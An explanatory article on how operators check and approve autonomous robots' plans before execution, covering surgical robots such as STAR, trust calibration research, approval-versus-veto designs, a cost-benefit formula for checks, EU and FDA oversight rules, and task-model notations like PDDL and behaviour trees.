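# Checking a robot's plan before it acts, and how trust in robots is built or lost

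## What a robot's plan is, who checks it, and what trust means

Many autonomous robots show a person their plan and wait for that person to accept it before they act. Surgeons work this way with some robots that mill bone or aim radiation, and versions of the arrangement exist in factories, remote operation and the driving of planetary rovers. This arrangement is called approval before execution. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call it management by consent and contrast it with management by exception, or a veto, under which the robot goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The robot's operator is the person responsible for approving, supervising or steering it.

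*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes two commercial systems of this kind. ROBODOC cuts the cavity in the bone that will hold a knee implant. Its software computes the cutting movements from a CT scan, and the surgeon verifies them and then watches the robot carry them out. CyberKnife treats tumours with beams of radiation, and the surgeon adjusts the automatically generated plan before treatment starts. In both cases, the robot waits so that a bad plan can be caught before it is carried out. This check takes time, and it may change how much the operator comes to trust the robot.

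### One job, from goal to movement

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is a research robot that sews two cut ends of bowel back together, an operation called an anastomosis. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, tested a keyhole-surgery version on synthetic bowel and then on four live pigs. A later review of robots in chest surgery, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. One arm carries a motorised suturing tool and another the cameras. Before the robot starts, a surgeon cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends in place with temporary stitches (stay sutures), and puts fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue.

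The surgeon sets the goal, which is a join that does not leak and leaves the bowel open. When the operator asks for a plan, the software waits for the pause between breaths, when the tissue is still. It then takes a three-dimensional image and lays out a row of stitch positions 3 mm apart between the markers. It produces two versions, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also places a simple box model of the tool at each position and estimates whether the tool would hit tissue. If the number of image points in the tool's way is more than 80% of the number that fit properly inside its jaw, the software warns the operator, who can ask for a new plan. Otherwise, the operator picks one of the two versions and approves it.

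The software then works out the task plan, the ordered list of actions the robot will carry out to reach the goal. It sets where the knots and running stitches go, and breaks each stitch into steps: approach the tissue, fire the needle, wait while a human assistant clears the loose thread, pull the thread tight. Each step uses a skill, such as firing the needle, and gives it a position and an angle. Engineers can write these layers down explicitly as a task model, which sets out the actions a job allows and their order, and a skill model, which describes how the robot performs one of those actions. The motion plan comes last and sets the path and timing of the movement within a single action. For STAR, this is a smooth trajectory for the tool, which the software converts into commands for nine motorised axes while keeping the shaft pivoting about the port in the abdominal wall.

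A surgeon who approves a STAR plan approves a row of points on a picture of tissue. The order of steps and the movements of the arm come afterwards, and the operator judges those mostly by watching a video view of the result. After every stitch, the cameras compare the tissue with the first image. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, which is over half the tool's jaw, the system recommends a new plan and the operator must approve it. Other suturing robots divide the work similarly. *STITCH 2.0* (2025) has one component that chooses where the needle enters, another that estimates how the robot is holding the needle, and a third that carries out the stitch.

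### What can be wrong with a plan

A plan can rest on a false premise, such as a scan that belongs to another patient or one taken before the anatomy moved. Yip and Das count matching the plan to the patient among the most important considerations for autonomy, and they say robots started early in orthopaedics because bone does not deform. TruDi, a navigation system (not a robot) that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, may have given surgeons a false premise. In an investigation that Tuoi Tre News ran as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters reporters reviewed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about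 the position of their instruments. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, denies any causal link, and the FDA cautions that such reports alone cannot establish blame. If a display wrongly shows an instrument in a safe spot, the surgeon cannot detect the mistake from the display and needs another source of information.

A robot can also calculate wrongly from correct inputs. ROSA One is a robot that holds and aims instruments for brain surgery. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021), a software fault could send its arm to an incorrect trajectory after an unusual series of events. This could happen if the robot shut down after the surgical team had matched the scan to the patient and, after the restart, the user interrupted a movement, chose to clear the arm out of the way, went through a calibration that the device prompted for, and pressed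 start. The manufacturer knew of three complaints worldwide, and the fault had led to an inaccurately placed electrode. The trade magazine 24x7, in *Zimmer Biomet Software Error Prompts Class I Recall*, adds that the software could misinterpret coordinates that users had entered. The arm could therefore line up with a different target from the correct one the surgeon had approved. Checking the arm's actual position helps catch this fault much more than checking the plan beforehand.

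A plan can also put steps in the wrong order. In STAR's sequence, the assistant clears the loose thread before the robot pulls the stitch tight. If those two steps were swapped, the thread could snag, even though each movement would still be one the robot makes safely hundreds of times. *STITCH 2.0* includes methods specifically to stop thread from tangling or crossing earlier stitches.

A plan's steps can all be sound while a movement between them is unsafe, since a row of dots on a screen does not show the path the tool takes from one to the next. Saeidi and colleagues ran STAR under conservative speed limits, partly to keep forces low where the tool passes through the abdominal wall. The smoother motion also made a small planning error in a tight corner less likely to damage the stay sutures or healthy tissue.

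A plan can also be calculated correctly for a goal nobody wanted. On synthetic bowel, STAR's stitches averaged 3.05 mm apart, almost exactly the planned 3 mm. Surgeons told to sew as they would in a patient averaged 2.28 mm by hand and 1.58 mm when operating a da Vinci surgical robot from a console. The 3 mm figure came from the team's earlier work on leak-free joins and may well be better. But if a surgeon wanted closer stitches, STAR would still accurately produce the planned spacing, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mismatch.

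Approval before execution can only catch what is already wrong, and visible, at the moment of approval. In the pigs, 29 of STAR's 86 stitches needed a manual adjustment by the operator, although the operator had approved the plans. Some of the causes arose during the operation itself: swollen tissue that no longer fitted the jaw, a tool that flexed against the port, gas leaking from the abdomen. On synthetic bowel, where fewer such things happen, the figure was 20 of 118. (A surgeon sewing by hand in a fifth pig repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so a third is not a scandalous number.)

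### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for how people respond to such a robot comes from two papers about automation in general. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to miss failures they were supposed to be monitoring for. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how people will then perform. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of whatever the machine does, and this can easily happen to the step of approving a robot's plan.

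*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Many studies of robots have since adopted this definition, according to *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020). In everyday terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake. Lee and See treat that willingness as an intention that grows out of the attitude, but under either definition trust comes before the act. Reliance is the act, which may be letting the robot proceed, checking it, or taking over. Trustworthiness is how well the robot actually performs, whatever people think of it.

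Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness, and people overtrust or undertrust the system when their trust is higher or lower than that. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew overtrusted a malfunctioning navigation system and did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills showed undertrust when they rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues conclude that designers should calibrate people's trust in robots rather than simply maximise it. Later work has added more specific terms, such as warranted and justified trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) review.

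A single overall level of trust is crude, though, and Lee and See add the idea of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it varies with the abilities of particular parts of a system, and high temporal specificity when it varies with changes from moment to moment. When STAR stitched synthetic bowel, 12 of the 20 corrections involved corner stitches, some of which the tool could hardly reach. A surgeon with well-calibrated trust would check the corners more closely than the straight runs, and more closely still once the tissue had begun to swell.

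### Why a trust score and a skipped check are different measurements

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can also watch whether people check the robot's plan. These don't measure the same thing, because people sometimes check a robot they say they trust or fail to check one they say they distrust.

A surgeon who rates their trust in STAR at six out of seven may still study every suture plan for a full minute, because the hospital requires it or the patient is frail. In the pig operations, Saeidi and colleagues used the same suturing method as in the tests on synthetic bowel but added checks, including the operator's approval before the needle fired. They did this to protect the animals and comply with animal care rules, not because of anyone's opinion of the robot. A surgeon with serious doubts, meanwhile, may approve a plan with little checking because two other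 things need attention at once. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, shortage of time and confidence in one's own skill among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, so not every case of misuse should be treated as overtrust.

Some of the experiments they review show the gap directly. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, even though participants in the same line of research said they preferred the automated aid. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire meant to measure complacency towards automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the rest, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See think that trusting people may be better at adjusting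 their trust to a particular machine, but say the idea needs further study.

One way to assess trust is to combine several kinds of evidence. Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, propose this for firefighters who operate a robot, since a questionnaire would get in the way during a fire. They plan to combine the firefighters' own ratings with gaze, reaction times and data from the robot and its controls. That should help, but gaze is still behaviour, and a firefighter may stop looking at the robot's display either because they trust the robot or because they are looking at the fire.

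### The puzzle about checking

STAR took 62 minutes on average to join a pig's bowel, while the surgeon working by hand on the fifth pig took under 26. Planning took 8.5 of the robot's minutes and supervision another 10.2, together about 30% of the total. Human checking accounts for only some of that time, because planning also included moving the camera and computing. The robot would have been slower than the surgeon even without the checking. Still, a robot saves much less of a surgeon's time if every plan needs the surgeon's attention.

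Another argument is that checking a robot's plan and trusting the robot exclude each other. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", which suggests that people rely on trust when they cannot check. The definition they describe as the most widely accepted, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), similarly treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions whether or not one can monitor or control them. On this view, someone who insists on inspecting every plan may seem not to trust the robot. An operator who doubts the robot enough to stop using it will see little of what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow.

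However, an operator who skips the check is acting as if the robot had already earned trust, and it may not have. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. An operator who checks plans is less prone to this problem. The robot still acts once its plan is approved, so the operator sees both what it planned and what it did, and well-founded trust would have to come from that sort of experience. Neither argument establishes how many of STAR's plans a surgeon ought to inspect, or whether inspecting two hundred of them would make a surgeon trust the robot more.

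## Choosing where in the work a person must approve

The number of a robot's plans a person should inspect depends partly on where in the job the inspection happens. Designers can have the operator steer the robot throughout, approve each step, approve the whole plan, hold a veto, or only supervise. With each option in this list, the operator decides less and the robot does more between decisions. Yip and Das sort surgical robots in a similar way, from direct control through shared control and supervised autonomy to full autonomy. However, their supervised category includes both surgeons who must approve a movement before the robot makes it and surgeons who can only stop the robot.

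One robot can use several approval arrangements in the same operation. The surgeon using STAR approved the planned row of stitches but left the arm's path to the software. In the pig operations, the surgeon also approved each firing of the needle. It therefore makes more sense to choose an arrangement for each action than for the robot as a whole.

### Steering throughout

A surgeon at a da Vinci console moves the hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient follow. The software works out which joints to turn but has no plan of its own, so there is nothing to approve. Steering suits work in which the surgeon has to keep judging the tissue and a wrong movement is hard to undo. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives removing bone as an example of an irreversible action.

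Shared control keeps the surgeon's hand on the tool but limits where the tool can go. With the MAKO robot for bone surgery, the surgeon moves the cutter and the arm resists at the edge of the region to be cut. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool. They attribute this arrangement to the FDA approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand over to a computer. The surgeon still depends on a computed boundary. Cho and colleagues note that such boundaries protect the patient only if the software has matched the scan to the patient accurately, because otherwise the arm resists in the wrong place.

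Steering also needs quick feedback. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a link with a workable lag of about 155 milliseconds. Soviet drivers steered the Lunokhod rovers on the Moon despite a round trip of over two seconds and slow pictures. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way, so a driver on Earth would see a rock too late to steer the rover around it.

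### Approving each step

The robot can propose each action and wait for a person to approve it. STAR worked this way when it operated on pigs, and supervision took about 28 seconds a stitch. Factory programmers do something similar when they test a new program on a robot arm. They run the program one instruction at a time at low speed while holding down an enabling switch, and the arm stops if they let go.

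Approving each action separately lets the operator judge it on fresh information. Tissue that looked fine when the surgeon approved the plan may have swollen by the tenth stitch. Designers can also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. STAR can withdraw its tool after approaching the tissue, but it can't undo a needle puncture, so an approval just before the needle fires prevents more harm than one just before the approach.

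Delay makes step-by-step approval expensive. If a signal takes 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover, each approval costs at least 40 minutes of waiting, and a job of twenty steps would spend more than 13 hours on approvals alone. The operator also has little time for other robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out, from two times. Interaction time (IT) is how long a robot needs the person's attention, and neglect time (NT) is how long it then works acceptably without it:

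fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot needs 30 seconds of checking for every 30 seconds of work, one operator can run two such robots (a fan-out of two). If the operator instead spends two minutes approving a plan that keeps the robot busy for 18 minutes, one person could in principle run ten. In practice the number is lower, because several robots may need attention at once.

### Approving the whole plan

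With ROBODOC, CyberKnife and STAR, the surgeon approves a plan covering many movements. Seeing the whole plan lets the surgeon check for problems that no single step would show, such as a gap between stitches at a corner. Much of the checking can also be done at a convenient time. A surgeon can study a ROBODOC plan before the operation, when another ten minutes takes up staff time but does not keep the patient under anaesthetic. Signal delay is another reason to approve many movements together, and the teams that drive NASA's Mars rovers usually send a day's commands or more at once.

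STAR's developers changed how the robot offered plans to the surgeon. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version whose software fitted a line through the fluorescent markers, planned the stitches along it, and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved. The surgeon could also shift the stitch positions. The 2022 version offered the surgeon a choice of two plans. The surgeon still had to keep watching after approving one, because about a third of the stitches in the pigs needed adjusting.

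It is not always obvious how far a robot may depart from a plan the surgeon has approved. Yip and Das explain that CyberKnife tracks the patient's breathing and updates the tumour's position during treatment, so the surgeon has in effect approved both a plan and a rule for correcting it. STAR's equivalent was a 3 mm limit on how far a marker could move. Designers who set such a limit are also choosing where a person must approve. With a 1 mm limit, the surgeon would probably have faced many more requests for approval, and with a 10 mm limit, the robot could have sewn tissue well away from where the surgeon had last seen it.

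In current systems for bone and brain surgery that include AI, the surgeon must usually turn the software's suggestion into a command for the robot, according to Cho and colleagues. They say this preserves oversight but limits how smoothly the parts of the system work together. Entering a command probably takes more attention than clicking "accept", but the surgeon could also mistype a correct suggestion.

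### Holding a veto

In 2018 Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that proposed lane changes and made them only after the driver confirmed. From April 2019, drivers could switch the confirmation off, and the car would then announce each lane change and make it unless the driver stopped it. Consumer Reports tested this setting in May 2019 and found that the car sometimes cut in too close to other vehicles, so the testers often had to intervene. The car proposed the same lane changes under both settings, but if a distracted driver did nothing, it would stay in its lane when confirmation was required and change lanes when it wasn't.

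A veto makes sense when waiting for an answer is dangerous. US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic system since 2014 that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. The pilot can override the system, but requiring approval would defeat much of its purpose, because the pilot may have blacked out or lost track of which way is up.

Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed airline pilots about cockpit automation and found that most preferred to approve an action before the automation carried it out. Under high time pressure or workload, they would accept a veto, where the automation acts unless the pilot stops it. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show which arrangement leads to fewer accidents. A busy pilot also has less time to notice an action that needs stopping, so a veto may amount to no check at all. Designers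 who offer one for busy periods should assume that many proposals will go through unread.

### Only supervising

Waymo's driverless taxis make turns and lane changes without human approval. In a confusing scene, such as an unusual road closure, the software can request advice from a remote worker while the car continues driving. The worker does not steer, and the software does not have to follow the advice. This lets a small staff look after many vehicles, because most cars need no attention most of the time. It also means the cars take most actions without a person checking them first.

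Surgery has not gone this far outside the laboratory, but approving a plan may become harder with robots like *SRT-H*, which *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists among current examples of autonomous surgery. This experimental robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. It learned from recorded demonstrations and chooses each action from what its cameras show at that moment. Because no complete motion plan exists when it starts, a surgeon could approve a general list of actions, or each action as it comes up, but not the full set of movements in advance.

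A supervisor who notices a problem also needs to be able to do something useful about it. Ficuciello and colleagues observe that with most forms of autonomy in keyhole surgery, a surgeon can take over from the robot. This may not be true in microsurgery, where robots could eventually work more finely than any human hand. A surgeon might then be able to stop the robot but not finish the operation. Ficuciello and colleagues generally want human control to match the robot's autonomy, but they argue that surgeons may have to give up control in some emergencies if the patient would benefit. That seems right if a pause would do more harm than the robot's likely mistakes, but the designers would have to establish this beforehand.

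### When a check pays for itself

Reversibility, delay, time pressure and the operator's workload all affect either the loss a check prevents or the loss it causes, so one comparison can include them. Suppose a fraction p of plans is faulty, and carrying out a faulty plan causes a loss L. A check catches a share d of the faulty plans (its detection rate) and wrongly rejects a share f of the sound ones (its false rejection rate). Each check causes a loss c, and each wrong rejection causes a further loss R.

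On average, the check saves p·d·L per plan. It costs c plus (1 − p)·f·R, where 1 − p is the fraction of plans that are sound and that a checker could therefore reject wrongly. The check pays if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

Suppose p = 0.01, d = 0.6, c = $40, f = 0.05 and R = $100. If a faulty plan causes a loss of $50,000, the check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300 per plan. It costs $40 + 0.99 × 0.05 × $100, or about $45, so it is worth doing. If the loss is $5,000, the check saves an average of $30 and still costs about $45, so it is not worth doing. The break-even loss is about $7,500.

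A mediocre check can be worthwhile when the stakes are high. If the loss were $50,000, a check that caught only 9% of faulty plans would just about pay for itself, as long as it didn't make anyone careless. If the loss were $5,000, the check would have to catch 90% of faulty plans, or faults would have to become 50% more common.

The same calculation applies to approving each step separately. If the job has twenty steps and the 1% chance of a fault is spread evenly over them, checking one step saves $15. If that check costs $45, as checking the whole plan did, it costs three times what it saves. Step-by-step approval is worthwhile only if each check costs less than $15 or catches faults that were not there when the operator approved the plan. STAR's operator did meet such faults. If each stitch that needed adjusting in the pigs counts as a faulty step, the chance of a fault at each step,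 p, is about 0.34. With the other figures unchanged, checking before every stitch is worth the cost once a bad stitch costs a little over $200.

The same figures can help in choosing between approval and a veto, which differ only when the operator doesn't answer in time. A robot that needs approval then stands idle, while a robot under a veto goes ahead unchecked. With the $50,000 loss, going ahead unchecked gives up the check's net benefit of about $255. The veto is therefore better for an unanswered plan only if waiting would cost more than that, as it easily could in an emergency.

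Most practical considerations affect L or c. An action the robot can easily undo has a small L. L should include only the loss that later safeguards, such as force limits or an emergency stop, would not prevent. Signal delay and time pressure raise c, as does having many robots per operator, because checking one plan takes attention away from the others.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to obtain. Putting a price on an injured patient is uncomfortable, and for a new robot p is a guess that improves as evidence accumulates. The detection rate needs particular care because how well people catch faults varies a good deal with the fault and the display. If a check finds 60% of all faulty plans but mostly the harmless ones, p·d·L overstates what the check saves. It is safer to do the calculation separately for each serious kind of fault.

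### What the rules require

Laws and standards for robots mostly require that a person be able to watch the machine and stop it. This is much weaker than requiring a person to approve each plan, and a manufacturer can often comply by providing a veto or supervision alone.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The degree of oversight must fit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily), disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. These rules do not require a surgeon to approve every plan a robot makes. The article requires confirmation only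 for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Article 14 is in section 2. The act's general application date is still 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), so readers may wrongly assume that the oversight duties already apply.

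A surgical robot with an AI planner would probably come under the 2028 date. The date for factory robots is less clear, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case under the amended rules. The main EU law for factory robots is the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It calls for autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, but the supervisor does not have to approve its route.

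ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robots and another on the installations around them. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It requires an emergency stop and a protective stop, which is triggered when a safety device detects, for example, a person entering the robot's area. In manual mode at reduced speed, the arm may move only while a person holds an enabling switch, and at no more than 250 mm per second. This helps people test new programs step by step, but the standard does not require a person to approve each plan once the robot is in production.

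The US FDA decides on medical robots product by product, so a surgeon's duty to approve a plan can come from the conditions the agency set for selling a particular robot. Yip and Das noted in 2017 that the da Vinci could technically move autonomously but that the FDA had not approved it for that use. The agency has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

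The FDA has also begun to write general guidance. On 24 September 2026, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) listed a draft on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit before marketing. The 50-page document covers topics including delay, control of instrument motion, software and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous and remotely operated ones, although some of its recommendations may be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). It is unclear whether the guidance would cover a robot like STAR, which plans and sews autonomously while a surgeon supervises. As a draft, the document does not bind manufacturers.

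The FDA scheduled a public workshop on the excluded robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's aim as an exchange of ideas to support the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc reports that the agenda included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. A workshop does not create duties, so this one did not require a person to approve each plan.

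An FDA discussion paper proposes sorting medical devices that use generative AI by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, with closer oversight as both increase, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks whether devices that take several steps on their own, with fewer opportunities for human review, need additional evaluation or oversight, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. The paper is not specifically about robots, but a surgical robot that used generative AI to plan its movements could raise the same question.

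## Task models: writing down what the robot may do and in what order

An operator who has to approve a plan needs something to compare it with. A surgeon might know from experience that STAR must not tighten a stitch while the thread is still loose, but a program could detect that mistake only if someone had written the rule down. Engineers put such rules in a task model. A person or a program can then check whether each action in the plan is allowed at that point.

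### Actions, preconditions and effects

A common notation for task models is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. In PDDL, the state of the world is a list of facts, such as "the robot is in room 1", and anything missing from the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot may perform it, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them.

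If s is the set of facts that are true now, the robot may perform action a only if every precondition of a is in s. The new set of facts is then

s′ = (s − deleted facts) + added facts

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final list contains every fact in the goal.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, used a standard PDDL problem in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The robot has three actions:

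| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move from one room to another | The robot is in the first room | The robot is in the second room and no longer in the first |
| Pick up a ball with a gripper | The ball and the robot are in the same room; the gripper is free | The gripper holds the ball and is no longer free; the ball is no longer in the room |
| Drop a ball from a gripper | The gripper holds the ball; the robot is in the room where the ball should go | The ball is in that room; the gripper is free and no longer holds the ball |

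### A plan with one fault

Suppose the robot starts in room 1 with both grippers free. Ball 1 is in room 1, ball 2 is in room 2, and the goal is to swap them. A planner proposes six steps:

1. Pick up ball 1 in room 1 with the left gripper.
2. Move from room 1 to room 2.
3. Pick up ball 2 in room 2 with the left gripper.
4. Drop ball 1 in room 2 from the left gripper.
5. Move from room 2 to room 1.
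6. Drop ball 2 in room 1 from the left gripper.

To check the plan, write down the facts before each step, compare them with the preconditions, and apply the effects.

| Step | Facts before the step | Preconditions | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot in room 1; left gripper free; right gripper free; ball 1 in room 1; ball 2 in room 2 | Robot in room 1; ball 1 in room 1; left gripper free | Yes |
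| 2 | Robot in room 1; left gripper holds ball 1; right gripper free; ball 2 in room 2 | Robot in room 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Robot in room 2; left gripper holds ball 1; right gripper free; ball 2 in room 2 | Robot in room 2; ball 2 in room 2; left gripper free | No, because the left gripper holds ball 1 |

The plan fails at step 3. Swapping steps 3 and 4 would repair it, and so would using the right gripper for ball 2.

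This fault is easy to miss because the robot can perform every action on the list in some situation, and the plan has it pick up each ball once and drop it in the correct room. A program that applied the effects without checking the preconditions could miss it too. After step 6, its list would show ball 1 in room 2 and ball 2 in room 1, as the goal requires. Signs of the fault would appear earlier, when the list showed the left gripper holding both balls after step 3, and free while still holding ball 2 after step 4.

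Chen and colleagues asked 30 people to accept or reject plans of this kind, written in plain English, and paid them a bonus for being right. When the language model GPT-4o wrote the plans and half were wrong, participants judged about 76% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With another set of plans, participants first read whether each plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. They still judged only 88% correctly, so some of them apparently did not understand or believe the explanation.

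Experts can make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample problem and solution to show it the format they wanted. The problem puts a robot called robot2 in room 1, but the solution starts by moving robot1 out of room 2. No fact places robot1 there, so the first step's precondition is not met. This is probably a typing error, and software can easily find such errors by tracing the state.

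### Hierarchies, state machines and behaviour trees

A flat list of actions is easy to trace but becomes tedious to read when it has hundreds of lines. A task hierarchy groups the actions under larger tasks. In *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays*, Johnston and Rabe describe a small hierarchy for Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot. It has five basic actions and two larger tasks: moving a handrail to a storage box and pushing a button.

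The recipe for moving a handrail covers four cases. If the rail is already in the box, the robot does nothing. If an arm already holds the rail, the robot carries it to the box and drops it. If the preferred arm is free, the robot picks up the rail with that arm, then carries it to the box and drops it. If that arm isn't available, the robot uses the other one.

An operator can read "move the rail to the box" and look at the details only if something seems odd, but a sensible title can hide a bad step. The planner is also limited to combining recipes engineers have written. Johnston and Rabe say their planner is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, but this has to mean a plan made from those recipes. If the robot could reach a rail only by pulling it closer with a tool, and nobody had written a recipe for that, the planner would not find a plan.

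A state machine describes a job as a set of situations, or states, and the events that move the robot between them. The surgical robot STAR uses a hand-built one, according to the article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. A state machine makes it easy to see what the robot will do next if, say, the needle jams, but harder to see everything that could happen over a whole job, because ten states can have up to 90 transitions between them. There may also be no readable version to inspect. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) observes that most state-machine systems for robots define the states and transitions directly in program code.

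Behaviour trees came to robotics from computer games, and *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) lists readability among their main advantages. The software sends a signal called a tick down from the top of the tree at a fixed rate, and each branch returns a status of success, failure or running. A sequence node succeeds only if all its branches succeed in order, while a selector node needs only one to succeed, so programmers use selectors for alternatives and fallbacks.

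*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries objects from one station to another. The robot's behavior tree keeps checking the battery. If the charge is below 30%, the robot drives to a charger and charges. Otherwise, it drives to the first station, tries up to three times to pick up an object, and takes the object to the second station. After charging, it resumes the job without repeating the steps it has finished.

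This tree clearly puts charging before everything else, but how its branches affect each other is less obvious. The charging branch has no step for putting an object down, so a robot whose battery runs low between stations would apparently take its load to the charger. That may be fine for a box of screws but not for a blood sample that has to stay cold. An operator who approves a behaviour tree is approving many possible sequences of actions, and may not have imagined all of them.

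Robot builders mostly say that behaviour trees help people understand a robot. One member of Ghzouli's team spent three months introducing the trees at a car company, and the team then surveyed 34 practitioners from industry and universities. Practitioners reported that the trees made the robot's decisions clearer and helped them communicate with colleagues, including non-technical ones. They disagreed about how much detail a tree should contain, and one complained that too much tends to "fragment and obfuscate". Ghzouli and colleagues also note that software libraries interpret some kinds of node differently, so the same tree can produce different behaviour depending on the library.

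These are the opinions of people who build robots, and thinking a behaviour tree is clear doesn't mean someone can find a fault in it. A 2025 study listed in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) compared behaviour trees with state machines for comprehension, correctness and usability. It concerned people specifying a robot's mission, which is more like a programmer's job than a surgeon's. A surgeon has to find faults in a plan that someone else's software produced, often within a minute or two.

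### Separating tasks from skills

None of these notations describes how a gripper closes on a ball. Robot builders usually leave that to a separate layer of skills, a separation that was already well developed in the 1990s. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues used one such arrangement, called 3T for its three tiers, at NASA's Johnson Space Center and described it in 1997 in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*.

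The top tier is a planner, which turns a goal into a partly ordered list of tasks. The middle tier is a sequencer, which breaks each task into smaller ones and switches skills on and off. To leave a room, for example, it might activate the skills for tracking the door, navigating, grasping and pulling. The bottom tier contains the skills, which read the sensors and move the robot. When a skill reports an event, such as a completed grasp, the sequencer starts the next action.

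A person can step in at each tier by setting goals for the planner, rearranging tasks in the sequencer, or guiding a single skill by hand. In 3T's semi-autonomous mode, the robot asked before each basic action whether the person or the robot should perform it. After trying this, Kortenkamp and colleagues concluded that users needed to be able to authorise groups of tasks at once to avoid repetitive questions.

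They also give an example of a task model exposing a person's mistake. In a simulated space station, a user who is supposed to grasp a light with the robot's left arm commands the right arm instead, and it grabs a fire extinguisher. The sequencer is waiting for a left-arm grasp, so it doesn't move on. The user notices and grasps the light with the left arm. Because a person performed the grasp, the sequencer also has the robot look at its other arm, and it adds the fire extinguisher to its record of the scene.

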